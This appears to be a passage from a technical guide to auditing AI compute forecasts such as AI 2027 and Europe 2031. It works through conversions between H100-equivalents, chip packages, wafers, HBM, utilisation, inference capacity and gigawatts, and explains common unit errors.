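| H100e per B300 | 7.5 to 2.3 | 0.40–1.30 | 0.46–1.51 | 2.1–7.0 |

The H100e rating affects the result most. Its low end, 2.3, is for a B300 sold outside a GB300 system, and its high end is the 4-bit claim. Moving from one to the other changes the number of packages, and therefore all three inputs, more than threefold. Under TPP, the measure AI 2027 uses, a B300 is 3.8 H100e, which would cut every input by about a third.

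If everyone uses the 8-bit rule, the rating is uncertain by only about 10%, and yield becomes the main source of error for logic and packaging. The logic requirement ranges from 0.97 million wafers with the best values of both yields to 2.5 million with the worst. The worst case is probably too pessimistic for a B300, because Epoch AI reports that a redesigned mask had resolved Blackwell's early packaging problems by late 2024.

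Memory per package affects the totals less than the other assumptions do, but it is the only one that changes which input is tightest. Changing the rating or packaging yield scales demand for packaging and memory together, and logic stays well below both across the range of yields. With 288 GB per package, demand is 2.7 times 2025 supply for memory and 2.2 times for packaging. With 192 GB, the memory ratio falls to 1.8 and packaging becomes the tighter input. The two ratios are equal at about 230 GB.

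The choice of supply estimate matters less. Using Epoch AI's older, lower 2025 figures would raise the shares by roughly 5% to 15% but would not change which input is most strained in each route.

### What the example leaves out

Actual HBM use per H100e was higher in 2025 than the example implies. The four largest American designers used about $31.5 billion of HBM, or 2.1 billion GB at $15 per GB. Epoch AI estimates that the designers it covers sold over 10 million H100e that year. That is as much as 210 GB per H100e sold, or about 160 GB if sales were closer to 13 million, compared with 116 GB in the 2026 mix.

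Part of the difference comes from chips such as the H20 and H200, which have a lot of memory for their rated speed. Some of the memory was in chips NVIDIA hadn't sold by the end of the year. Memory and packaging go into a chip about eight weeks before its sale. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, that lead alone makes a year's component use about 15% higher than its sales suggest. The example counts only the components in finished chips and normal packaging losses, so it probably understates what a real year of growth would take.

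It also covers only the package, as Epoch AI's component estimates do, and so leaves out the silicon in some of the surrounding equipment. The most common B300 systems have one NVIDIA Grace processor for every two B300s, so 20 million B300s could require 10 million Graces.

The routes would rank differently again by electricity use. At the power limits in Epoch AI's sales table, 50 million H100s could draw 35 gigawatts, 20 million B300s 28 gigawatts, 21.5 million TPU v7s 21 gigawatts and 75 million Trainium2s 38 gigawatts. These figures exclude cooling and the rest of the server. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips. At that density, sites housing 5.7 million Rubins would need about 14 gigawatts in total.

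## From peak speed to work done

Two companies with identical chips can get very different amounts of work out of them. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and rated speed doesn't include these delays. An auditor who wants to know what a stock of hardware can do therefore also needs to convert peak speed to work done, and this conversion differs between training a model and running one.

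### Training FLOP

The computation in a training run is

training FLOP = chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds.

Forecasters usually use "utilisation" to mean model FLOP utilisation, which counts only the arithmetic the model itself requires. It excludes calculations that some training software repeats to save memory.

The compute forecast behind AI 2027 lists training runs for five fictional models, Agent-0 to Agent-4. Agent-2 trains from April 2026 to March 2027, while the world has about 38 million H100e. The leading company uses 14% of that and spends 36% of its share on training, which comes to about 1.9 million H100e. Dean assumes 40% utilisation in one chart. At the H100's 16-bit rate, that gives

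1.9 million × 990 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 31.5 million s ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Dean's table of the company's yearly compute budget uses 30% instead, which lowers the total to 1.8 × 10²⁸. Both percentages are assumptions, and developers rarely publish the utilisation of their largest runs.

The training runs fit the lower value better. For each model, the next table divides the FLOP that Dean lists by the FLOP its hardware could have done at peak speed, counting the first and last months of training in full.

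| Model | H100e used for training | Months | Listed FLOP | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | 240,000 | 8 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 20% |
| Agent-1 | 650,000 | 8 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 30% |
| Agent-2 | 1.9 million | 12 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 33% |
| Agent-3 | 2.3 million | 6 | 1 × 10²⁸ | 28% |
| Agent-4 | 2.9 million | 5 | 1 × 10²⁸ | 27% |

Dean rounds the FLOP figures heavily, so the percentages are rough. Still, an auditor who applied 40% to every row would wrongly conclude that the company had left some of its chips idle.

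The FLOP total also depends on numerical precision. Dean describes an early-2027 training run as 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 8-bit precision.

### From FLOP back to chips

Reversing the formula gives

chips = FLOP ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × seconds).

The table shows how many H100s a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take at 16 bits.

| Duration | 40% utilisation | 30% utilisation | 20% utilisation |
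|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.6 million | 2.1 million | 3.2 million |
| 6 months | 3.2 million | 4.3 million | 6.4 million |
| 3 months | 6.4 million | 8.5 million | 12.8 million |

The answers differ by a factor of eight, and the FLOP total isn't enough to determine which is right. If the chips were B300s, every number would be 2.5 times lower.

A FLOP total is more useful for ruling out impossible combinations of chip count, run time and precision. For example, completing this run in a year on 500,000 H100s at 16 bits would require 128% utilisation.

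### Why generating text depends on memory

When a chip runs a model, it first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. Eric Schreiber of the AI company Aleph Alpha explains that arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode.

The chip has to read each of the model's weights from HBM before using it. For every token, it does about two operations with that weight, a multiplication and an addition. All the tokens of a 1,000-token prompt are available from the start, so the chip can read a weight once and do 2,000 operations with it. When the model writes an answer, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read every weight again for each token and does only two operations with it each time.

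Dividing a chip's peak rate by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it can do in the time it takes to read one byte.

| Chip and precision | Peak rate, trillion operations per second | Bandwidth, TB/s | Operations per byte | Tokens per reading to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 990 | 3.35 | 300 | 300 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 3.35 | 590 | 300 |
| B300, 16-bit | 2,500 | 8 | 310 | 310 |
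| B300, 8-bit | 5,000 | 8 | 625 | 310 |
| B300, 4-bit | 15,000 | 8 | 1,900 | 470 |

The last column is the number of tokens that must share each reading of the weights to keep the arithmetic units busy. An H100 that generates text for one user in 8 bits does two operations per byte of weights it reads, so it runs at 0.3% of its peak speed. The B300's extra 4-bit speed makes the imbalance worse, because NVIDIA tripled the arithmetic rate without making the memory faster.

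A whole server has the same problem. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, eight B200s have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 TB/s. Suppose a model uses 55 billion parameters per token, as Nemotron 3 Ultra does, and stores each in 4.5 bits. The server has to read 31 GB for each token, so it can't generate more than about 2,100 tokens per second for a single user. Its arithmetic units could handle about 650,000 tokens per second at the B200's dense 4-bit rate, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives as 9,000 trillion operations per second per chip.

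Operators narrow the gap by batching, which means generating text for many users at once so that they share each reading of the weights. Batching helps less with the many large models that use only some of their parameters for each token, because different users' tokens need different ones. A model that uses a tenth of its parameters per token needs a batch roughly ten times as large to reuse each weight as often as a model that uses all of them.

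The model also stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation, called the KV cache. Each user has a separate cache, which the chip has to read for every new token. Batching doesn't reduce that reading, and the caches for a large batch of long conversations may not fit in memory.

Larger batches also make each user wait longer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off between speed and cost per token. The limits in the model are arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency (the delay before data arrive).

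### The Inference Performance Index

Inference capacity therefore has to be defined for a particular workload. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* considers serving one model, Kimi K2.6, on all 3.4 million of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a more general measure, the Inference Performance Index (IPI). Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, presents it as a comparison that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

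*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, describes how the index estimates the number of requests a chip can serve at once in an agentic task. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier context in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, links to other chips and support for low precision.

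On this index, a GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200. VR200, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, or about 18 times that of an H200. The gain from the H200 to the GB300 is larger than one would expect from any single specification.

| Measure | GB300 relative to H200 |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7× |
| Memory capacity | 2.0× |
| 8-bit peak rate | 2.5× |
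| TPP | 3.8× |
| Peak rate at each chip's lowest precision | 7.6× |
| Inference Performance Index | 8× |

One possible reason is that the weights take up a fixed amount of memory. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights fills 1,000 GB. An eight-chip H200 server has 1,128 GB, which leaves 16 GB per chip for users' context. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,700 GB, which leaves about 270 GB per chip, or 17 times as much. The example is simplified, but it shows how a chip with twice the memory can serve far more than twice as many long conversations if it belongs to a larger, well-connected group.

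#### Growth in inference capacity

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applies the index to Epoch AI's chip sales data. It estimates that inference capacity grew 4.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Rated 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times over the same period.

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. By mid-2026, they made up half of the world's 8-bit capacity but 73% of its inference capacity on the index. Per H100e, they provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity as the other chips did on average. Google's TPU v7 contributed about 14% of the total.

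Growth in memory bandwidth can't explain the difference by itself. A B300 has 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth per H100e, slightly less than the H100's 3.35 and well below the H200's 4.8. With these specifications, NVIDIA's sales excluding the H20 suggest that it sold 1.5 to 2.1 times as much bandwidth in the first ten months of 2025 as in 2024, depending on the unknown split between H100s and H200s. Rated 8-bit capacity grew by a factor of 2.1, so bandwidth grew no faster than capacity.

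Epoch AI expects growth in inference capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The gap with H100e could also reverse, because a switch to Rubin would raise H100e faster than the capacity to run agents. One Rubin counts as 3.5 B300s under the 8-bit rule, but the index gives it only about 2.2 times a GB300's capacity.

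#### How far to trust the index

The index describes what the hardware should be able to do but leaves out software quality and the efficiency of particular models. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. The interval of 4.2 to 5.1 covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies shipped, so it doesn't include this kind of error.

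If every type of chip falls short by the same proportion, the growth estimate stays the same. If Blackwells deliver only half their modelled capacity while all other chips deliver theirs in full, the total for mid-2026 would be 36% lower. Growth over the year would also be lower, but still at least 2.9-fold, slightly above the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity.

### Measured throughput

SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark measures how fast open models run on real chips. *About InferenceX* describes the benchmark's AgentX test, which imitates recorded sessions of AI coding agents, keeping the length and timing of the requests but replacing the text. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes. One version limits requests to 256K tokens, which matches the context length in Epoch AI's index (256 × 1,024 ≈ 262,000).

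InferenceX also has simpler tests with one prompt and one answer. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* listed results for DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. At 75 tokens per second per user, a B200 generated 255 tokens per second in total and a B300 generated 247. At 100, the B300 was ahead. The chips ran different serving software, so a 3% gap means little.

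The B300 has a clearer lead in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists eight B300s running DeepSeek R1 at 70,326 tokens per second, which is 20% faster than eight B200s. The gain was also 20% on gpt-oss 120B, but the B300s were 1% slower on the image model Qwen3-VL. In 72-chip racks, the B300's gains over the B200 ranged from 19% to 39%. Most of these results fall between the 8-bit rule's prediction of no gain and TPP's prediction of 50%.

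The DeepSeek R1 result also gives a measured utilisation. The model uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so each B300 did roughly

70,326 ÷ 8 × 2 × 37 × 10⁹ ≈ 650 trillion operations per second,

or about 5% of its dense 4-bit peak (13,500 trillion for a B300 outside a GB300 system). The real figure is somewhat higher because this leaves out prompt processing and the attention calculations. Dean assumes 10% for OpenAI's public services in 2024, far below the 30% or 40% used for training.

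Software can matter as much as the chip. A forum post on SemiWiki about an earlier round of InferenceX results describes AMD's MI355X as decent at 4-bit arithmetic within a single server. The MI355X fell well behind the B200 when the testers combined 4-bit arithmetic with two techniques for spreading a model over many chips. AMD's optimisations didn't work well together, which an H100e figure can't reflect.

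Some published comparisons also use a different precision for each chip. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists the B300 as 29% cheaper to run than the B200 on the model Qwen3.5 397B, but the B300 used 4-bit arithmetic and the B200 used 8-bit.

#### Counting agents

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis replays real coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can run while meeting targets for response time and output speed. Wccftech reports 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a 41-fold difference, compared with 8-fold on Epoch AI's index.

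The targets probably explain much of this. If an H200 can serve ten agents but all of them miss the speed target, none of them count. With a looser target, the ratio would probably be smaller. Per megawatt, the GB300's advantage was about 24-fold.

### AI 2027's switch to bandwidth

Dean measures computing capacity in TPP and calls it most relevant to training but also "a strong proxy for inference compute". Evidence from 2026 suggests that it is a weaker proxy. TPP rises 1.5-fold from the B200 to the B300, more than throughput did in any of these tests. It rises 3.8-fold from the H200 to the GB300, about half the gain on Epoch AI's index.

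To estimate how many copies of an AI can run at once, Dean switches to memory bandwidth and calls it the most direct measure of inference performance. The unit, the H100-bandwidth-equivalent, is 3.6 TB/s, halfway between two versions of the H100. A B200 counts as 2.2 of these units. Cerebras' WSE-3, a wafer-sized chip, counts as 5,800, although its 44 GB of fast memory is about half an H100's.

Dean expects the leading company to have its own inference chip in 2027, worth 100 H100e by TPP and 200 H100s by bandwidth. The company's inference hardware therefore looks twice as large in one unit as in the other. (The "chip" has the silicon of 60 H100s, so it is closer to a server.)

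In Dean's example, a model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB in 4-bit form. The context of 440 copies, at 20,000 tokens each, takes up another 11 TB. The chip reads all 16 TB at 720 TB/s for every new token, so each copy generates 45 tokens per second. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies.

The company could instead spread the model over each group of ten chips and run only ten copies per group. Each copy would generate 1,350 tokens per second, but the thousand chips would run only 1,000 copies. Total output would fall from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. The number of copies and their speed therefore depend on how the operator balances the two, as well as on the number of chips.

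The calculation includes bandwidth and memory capacity, but it has no limit on arithmetic. With 440 copies at 45 tokens per second, each chip would have to do

440 × 45 × 2 × 10 × 10¹² ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

That is almost exactly the 4-bit peak of a chip worth 100 H100e under TPP, so the example needs 100% utilisation.

Dean's forecast for the first quarter of 2027 has the same problem. It has 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips, which would take about 87% of the chips' 4-bit peak, rising to 98% in the second quarter. At 40% utilisation, the first-quarter copies would run at about 105 tokens per second. The real limit might be higher, because Dean counts parameters in "dense-equivalent" terms and a model that uses only some of its parameters per token could need less arithmetic. Dean expects the model to shrink to 2 trillion parameters by the fourth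 quarter, when the forecast would need only 26% of peak.

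## How mixed units spoil an audit, and how to keep them apart

An audit multiplies and divides a series of figures, so one wrong factor carries through to the answer, often without making it look absurd. The worked examples below mostly use AI 2027's figures for 2027, an output of 60 million H100e and a year-end stock of 100 million H100e.

### Five errors and their sizes

#### Reading H100e as packages

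Dean's 60 million H100e contain as much silicon as 25 million H100-sized dies. With two dies in each package, that is 12.5 million packages. Reading 60 million H100e as 60 million packages therefore overstates the number of packages 4.8-fold.

The error in memory can be much smaller. Sixty million H100s contain 4.8 billion GB of HBM, and 12.5 million packages, each with a B300's 288 GB, contain 3.6 billion GB. An auditor who assumes 60 million H100s therefore overestimates memory by only a third, but one who assumes 60 million B300s gets over 17 billion GB.

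For chips weaker than the H100, the error is an undercount instead. Reading an H100e total for A100s as a chip count would miss two-thirds of the chips.

#### Counting efficiency twice

An H100e figure already includes improvements in chip speed. Dean's output grows 12-fold from 2024 to 2027, from 5 million to 60 million H100e. Applying the forecast's efficiency gain of 1.35x a year on top of that gives

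5 million × 12 × 1.35³ ≈ 148 million H100e.

The same mistake can make a total too small. Dividing 60 million H100e by a performance density of 2.4 correctly gives 25 million H100-sized dies. Dividing those by Rubin's forecast area of 2.4 H100 dies gives 10.4 million Rubin packages. Dividing by Rubin's sixfold speed instead gives only 4.2 million, because it counts the gain in performance density twice.

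Spending does need an efficiency adjustment. Dean expects the leading company's computing capacity to grow 3.4x a year and its spending on compute to grow 2.4x, because each dollar buys more. (The ratio implies a gain of 1.4x a year in computing per dollar, which is the rate Dean gives elsewhere, although this passage says 1.5x.)

#### Changing precision partway

Suppose a factory makes a million B300s in the first year and a million in the last. Under the 8-bit rule, each year's output is 2.5 million H100e. Output in the last year appears to rise to 3.8 million if the auditor switches to TPP for that year, or to 7.5 million if the auditor switches to NVIDIA's 4-bit comparison instead.

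This can easily happen when the first year comes from Epoch AI's database, which uses the 8-bit rule, and the last from AI 2027, which uses TPP. The size of the error depends on which chips are counted. An H100 has the same value under both rules, and so does a TPU v7. If B300s supplied 65% of a year's 8-bit total and H100s and TPU v7s supplied the rest, switching to TPP would raise the total by about a third.

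#### Comparing a stock with a year's output

Treating the 2027 stock of 100 million H100e as that year's output overstates production by 67%.

The error grows as the industry slows down. If output rises by a factor of g each year and chips never wear out, then in the long run

stock ÷ yearly output = g ÷ (g − 1).

At 2.5x annual growth, the stock is 1.7 times the latest year's output. At 1.25x, the rate Dean expects for chip production after 2027, the stock is five times the latest year's output, or about three times if chips last four years. Confusing the two is therefore tolerable for 2027 but could ruin an audit of the 2030s.

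#### Scaling memory with the number of chips

Suppose a company ships a million H100s in one year and two million B300s in a later year. Its memory use rises 7.2-fold, from 80 million GB to 576 million GB. The next table shows what an auditor would estimate for the later year by scaling the first year's memory use in proportion to some other quantity.

| Quantity used for scaling | Growth | Estimated HBM, million GB | Shortfall |
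|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 2× | 160 | 3.6-fold |
| Dies | 4× | 320 | 1.8-fold |
| H100e, 8-bit rule | 5× | 400 | 1.4-fold |

None of these quantities works as a general substitute. Rubin and the B300 both have 288 GB of memory, so in a switch between them, total memory does scale with the number of packages. Scaling it with H100e would overestimate it 3.5-fold.

### What a stock figure includes

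A chip counts as made when it passes its final tests. It may then wait in a warehouse before its maker sells it, and wait again before its owner switches it on. Published "stocks" differ in whether they count chips when they are made, sold or switched on.

The gap between chips made and chips sold can be large. Cambricon made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, according to the annual report that Epoch AI cites. The report's growth rates imply that Cambricon made about 25,000 chips in 2024 but sold 39,000. If both counts cover the same products, about 14,000 of the chips sold in 2024 were made in earlier years.

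NVIDIA's unsold chips matter more to the world total. In January 2026, NVIDIA held $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of NVIDIA's inventory to AI chips and treats about 700,000 of the finished ones as H200s. At a production cost of roughly $7,500 per Blackwell, the rest would be about 600,000 Blackwells. Together, these are about 2.2 million H100e, or 15% of the 15 million that Epoch AI had counted as sold worldwide. Epoch AI's component estimates include these unsold chips but its sales figures don't, so dividing one by the other needs care.

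The next gap is between sold and running. Epoch AI's TPU figures count chips that Broadcom has manufactured, whether or not Google has installed them. Amazon's "1.4 million chips landed", the figure behind the Trainium2 revision, could refer to either stage. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by splitting its NVIDIA counts into deployed, installing and announced. Only the first of those belongs in an operating stock. (The index describes its count of Blackwells as a count of dies but lists an NVL72 rack as 72 GPUs, which is its number of packages.)

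#### Retirements

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its count, though it thinks AI chips probably last three to six years. The outputs in Dean's table, plus the 2 million H100e that existed before 2023, add up to 105 million H100e by the end of 2027. Dean assumes that chips last four years, so the 4 million made by the end of 2023 would be retired by then, leaving 101 million, close to the table's 100 million. The match is worse for 2026, when the same rule gives 43 million and the table has 40 million.

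So far, retirements hardly matter, because recent output is much larger than earlier output. A three-year chip life would lower the 2027 total only to 96 million. If output grew only 1.25x a year, however, the chips made four years earlier would equal 41% of the current year's output. About two-fifths of production would then replace retired chips rather than add to the stock.

### Weeks between components and sales

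Epoch AI's estimates of the lag between component use and sale have quite wide ranges.

| Input | Weeks before sale | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Finished logic wafer | 10 | 8–14 |
| HBM | 8 | 8–16 |
| CoWoS packaging | 8 | 6–10 |

For quarterly figures, Epoch AI assigns 77% of a chip's logic wafers to the quarter before its sale, since 10 weeks is 77% of a 13-week quarter. It assigns two-thirds of the memory and packaging to that earlier quarter. If a designer sells 1.2 million chips between April and June, the HBM for 800,000 of them counts towards January to March.

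When output is growing, the lag raises a year's component use above what its sales imply by a factor of

yearly growth ^ (weeks of lag ÷ 52).

Dean's output grows 2.4x in 2027. If it kept growing at that rate into 2028, component use in 2027 would exceed the year's sales by 14% for memory and packaging and by 18% for logic. With a 16-week lag, memory use would exceed sales by 31%.

Company fiscal years can shift the dates further. NVIDIA's fiscal 2025 ran from February 2024 to January 2025, so it earned almost all of that year's $102.3 billion in compute revenue in calendar 2024. It earned $111.0 billion in the following nine months alone.

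### Gigawatts as a unit of compute

Some scenarios state compute as the electrical power that AI hardware needs. This is useful for planning power stations or grid connections, but the power needed per H100e changes every year. Dean's table shows how quickly it changes, and the last row below gives total power divided by the stock.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
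| Listed power per H100e | 1.3 kW | 1.0 kW | 750 W | 700 W | 550 W |
| Total power, GW | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |
| Stock, millions of H100e | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Average power per H100e in the stock | 1.25 kW | 1.06 kW | 830 W | 730 W | 620 W |

Converting the 62 GW of 2027 at the 2023 rate of 1.3 kW would give 48 million H100e, less than half the forecast.

Using the 2027 rate of 550 W doesn't quite work either, because it gives 113 million H100e. The listed rates seem to describe each year's new chips. At 550 W, the 60 million H100e added in 2027 need 33 GW, which added to the previous year's 29 GW gives exactly 62 GW. The earlier totals match to within rounding if each retired H100e frees 1.3 kW.

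The 550 W figure matches Dean's estimate of about 3,300 W for a Rubin in its data centre, divided by a projected 6 H100e per Rubin. With NVIDIA's published ratings instead, the same 3,300 W would be 825 W per H100e at 16-bit precision and 375 W at 8-bit. Converting gigawatts to H100e therefore also requires stating the precision.

Recorded growth also differs by unit. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew about fourfold each year. Over the two years, these rates compound to 9-fold growth in power and about 16-fold growth in computing capacity.

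#### What the power figure covers

The power limit of a chip, the power drawn by its server and the capacity of the building are three different quantities. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's estimate that 15 million H100e need over 10 GW, or about 670 W each. The H100's own limit is 700 W, so this estimate probably covers little more than the chips. Another figure, about 30 GW for the start of 2026, covers whole data centres and works out at 2 kW per H100e for the same stock. The difference would include power for servers and cooling, and perhaps some unused capacity.

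### Converting Europe 2031

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues, 2026), a scenario about Europe's position as AI advances, uses that 30 GW as its starting point and measures world compute in gigawatts throughout. The current version projects about 370 GW by 2031. It cites a 2025 forecast of 435 GW for 2030 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and expects slower growth, mainly because the supply of EUV machines is limited.

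A draft from May 2026 started from a newer AI Futures Project forecast of 300 GW for 2030 and extended it to 373 GW in 2031. The current version keeps the 2031 estimate, rounded to 370 GW, but omits the 300 GW. The forecast for 2030 fell by 31%, from 435 GW to 300 GW. Comparing the 435 GW with the current version's 370 GW gives a cut of only 15%, because the 370 GW is for 2031. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project has since released another scenario with over a dozen supplements, which are worth checking for a later forecast.

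Converting the 370 GW to H100e requires an assumption about efficiency. If the average stays at 2 kW per H100e, the total is

370 GW ÷ 2 kW = 185 million H100e.

If efficiency instead improves 1.26x a year for five years, a historical trend that Dean takes from Epoch AI, the average falls to about 630 W and the total becomes

370 GW ÷ 0.63 kW ≈ 590 million H100e.

Power grows 12-fold from the start of 2026 in both cases, while computing capacity grows 12-fold in the first and 39-fold in the second. Computing capacity per watt will almost certainly improve somewhat, so the first case is best treated as a lower bound on capacity growth.

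Using Dean's 550 W would give 670 million H100e, which is fairly close to the second result, but only by coincidence. Dean's total for the end of 2025 is 15 GW, half of Europe 2031's 30 GW for almost the same date, so the two apparently count different things. If the AI Futures Project's newer forecast uses Dean's narrower measure, Europe 2031's starting and ending figures are in different units. In that case, growth from a 15 GW start would be about 25-fold, not 12-fold.

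#### A stock compared with six years of output

Europe 2031 checks its forecast of 373 GW against chip supply. It estimates that half of the world's EUV capacity could produce 390 to 430 GW of AI compute between 2026 and 2031, and concludes that the forecast is within that limit. But the 373 GW is a stock, while the limit is cumulative output, which also has to cover any chips that wear out before the end of 2031.

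At its present growth rate of about 2.2x a year, the scenario adds about 36 GW of chips in 2026. If those chips and all older ones had retired by the end of 2031, factories would need to have made 373 + 36 = 409 GW, which is inside the range instead of below it. With a strict four-year life, the chips made in 2027 would need replacing too.

#### China's share in two units

The unit can also change a country's ranking. Europe 2031 puts China's current share of world compute at 11.5% when measured in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese hardware is less power-efficient. Those two shares imply that China uses about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as the rest of the world.

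In the scenario, China's share reaches around 15% by 2031 when measured in gigawatts, or about 7% in H100e if the efficiency gap stays the same. Europe 2031 acknowledges the distortion but keeps gigawatts, partly because it mainly compares Europe with the US, and both use the same hardware.

### The audit in six steps

The steps below turn AI 2027's output for 2027 into physical quantities.

1. Fix the unit and precision. AI 2027 uses TPP, so a B300 counts as 3.8 H100e, a TPU v7 as 2.3 and a Rubin as 8.9 throughout.
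2. Turn the stock into yearly output. Dean lists the output directly, as 60 million H100e. An auditor who had only the stocks would subtract 40 million from 100 million and add back any retirements.
3. Choose a chip mix. Dean's 25 million H100-sized dies, in packages of two, make a reasonable middle case. For a low case, assume that every chip is a Rubin. For a high case, assume no Rubins at all, with B300s supplying 65% of the capacity and TPU v7s the rest.
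4. Convert the packages to components. The table below uses the component formulas with a logic yield of 60%, a packaging yield of 90% and 288 GB per package. For TPU v7s, it uses 97% and 192 GB.
5. Shift for lead time. Chips sold during 2027 need wafers finished between late October 2026 and late October 2027, and memory and packaging from about two weeks later in each year. If supply grows 1.65x a year, that window contains about 7% less memory and packaging than calendar 2027. (An auditor can shift either supply or demand, but doing both counts the lag twice.)
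6. Report a range, and say which assumption sets each end.

| | Rubins only | Dean's silicon area | B300s and TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages, millions | 6.8 | 12.5 | 19.3 |
| Dies, millions | 13.5 | 25 | 38.5 |
| Logic wafers, millions | 0.40 | 0.75 | up to 1.1 |
| CoWoS wafers, millions | 0.47 | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| HBM, billion GB | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

The chip mix alone changes every row by a factor of more than two. Uncertain yields widen the range further. With Epoch AI's yield ranges for the B200, the middle case needs 0.6 to 1.6 million logic wafers, 0.8 to 1.2 million CoWoS wafers and 3.8 to 5.5 billion GB of HBM.

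### Does AI 2027 allow for memory per chip?

The middle case is possible only because Dean forecasts silicon area separately from efficiency. With only an H100e total, the auditor would have had to guess the silicon area.

The production forecast has no such figure for memory. It assumes that HBM production grows 1.65x a year and applies the same rate to the number of H100-sized dies, which gives 4.5-fold growth from 2024 to 2027. This is valid only if the amount of memory per die stays constant.

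Dean's section on running models suggests that it won't. It lists 90 GB for an average H100 and 768 GB for a version of Rubin expected in 2027. If that version has the forecast Rubin area of 2.4 H100 dies, it carries 320 GB per H100-sized die. The leading company's own inference chip comes out similarly, at 17.8 TB for the area of 60 H100s, or about 300 GB per die. (A footnote describes that chip's memory as 360 stacks of 24 GB, which would hold only 8.6 TB, so the true figure may be half as large.)

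The 5.5 million dies of 2024 carry about 0.5 billion GB of memory, at 90 GB each. The next table compares the memory supply in 2027, if it grows from that level, with the amount 25 million dies would need before packaging losses.

| HBM in 2027 | Billion GB |
|---|---|
| Supply at 1.65x growth a year | 2.2 |
| Supply at 2x growth a year | 4.0 |
| Need with 288 GB per Rubin | 3.0 |
| Need with 768 GB per Rubin | 8.0 |

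Dean cuts the 2x rate to 1.65x mainly because taller memory stacks are harder to make. Dean doesn't specify whether "HBM production" means stacks or gigabytes, which matters because a 12-layer stack holds 50% more memory than an 8-layer one if each layer has the same capacity. If it means stacks, taller stacks already provide some of the extra memory per chip.

The starting level may also be too low. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers used $12.1 billion of HBM in 2024, or about 0.8 billion GB at $15 per gigabyte. If that grew 1.65x a year, supply would reach 3.6 billion GB in 2027. That is enough for 25 million dies in 288 GB Rubins, but less than half of what the same number of dies would need in the 768 GB version.
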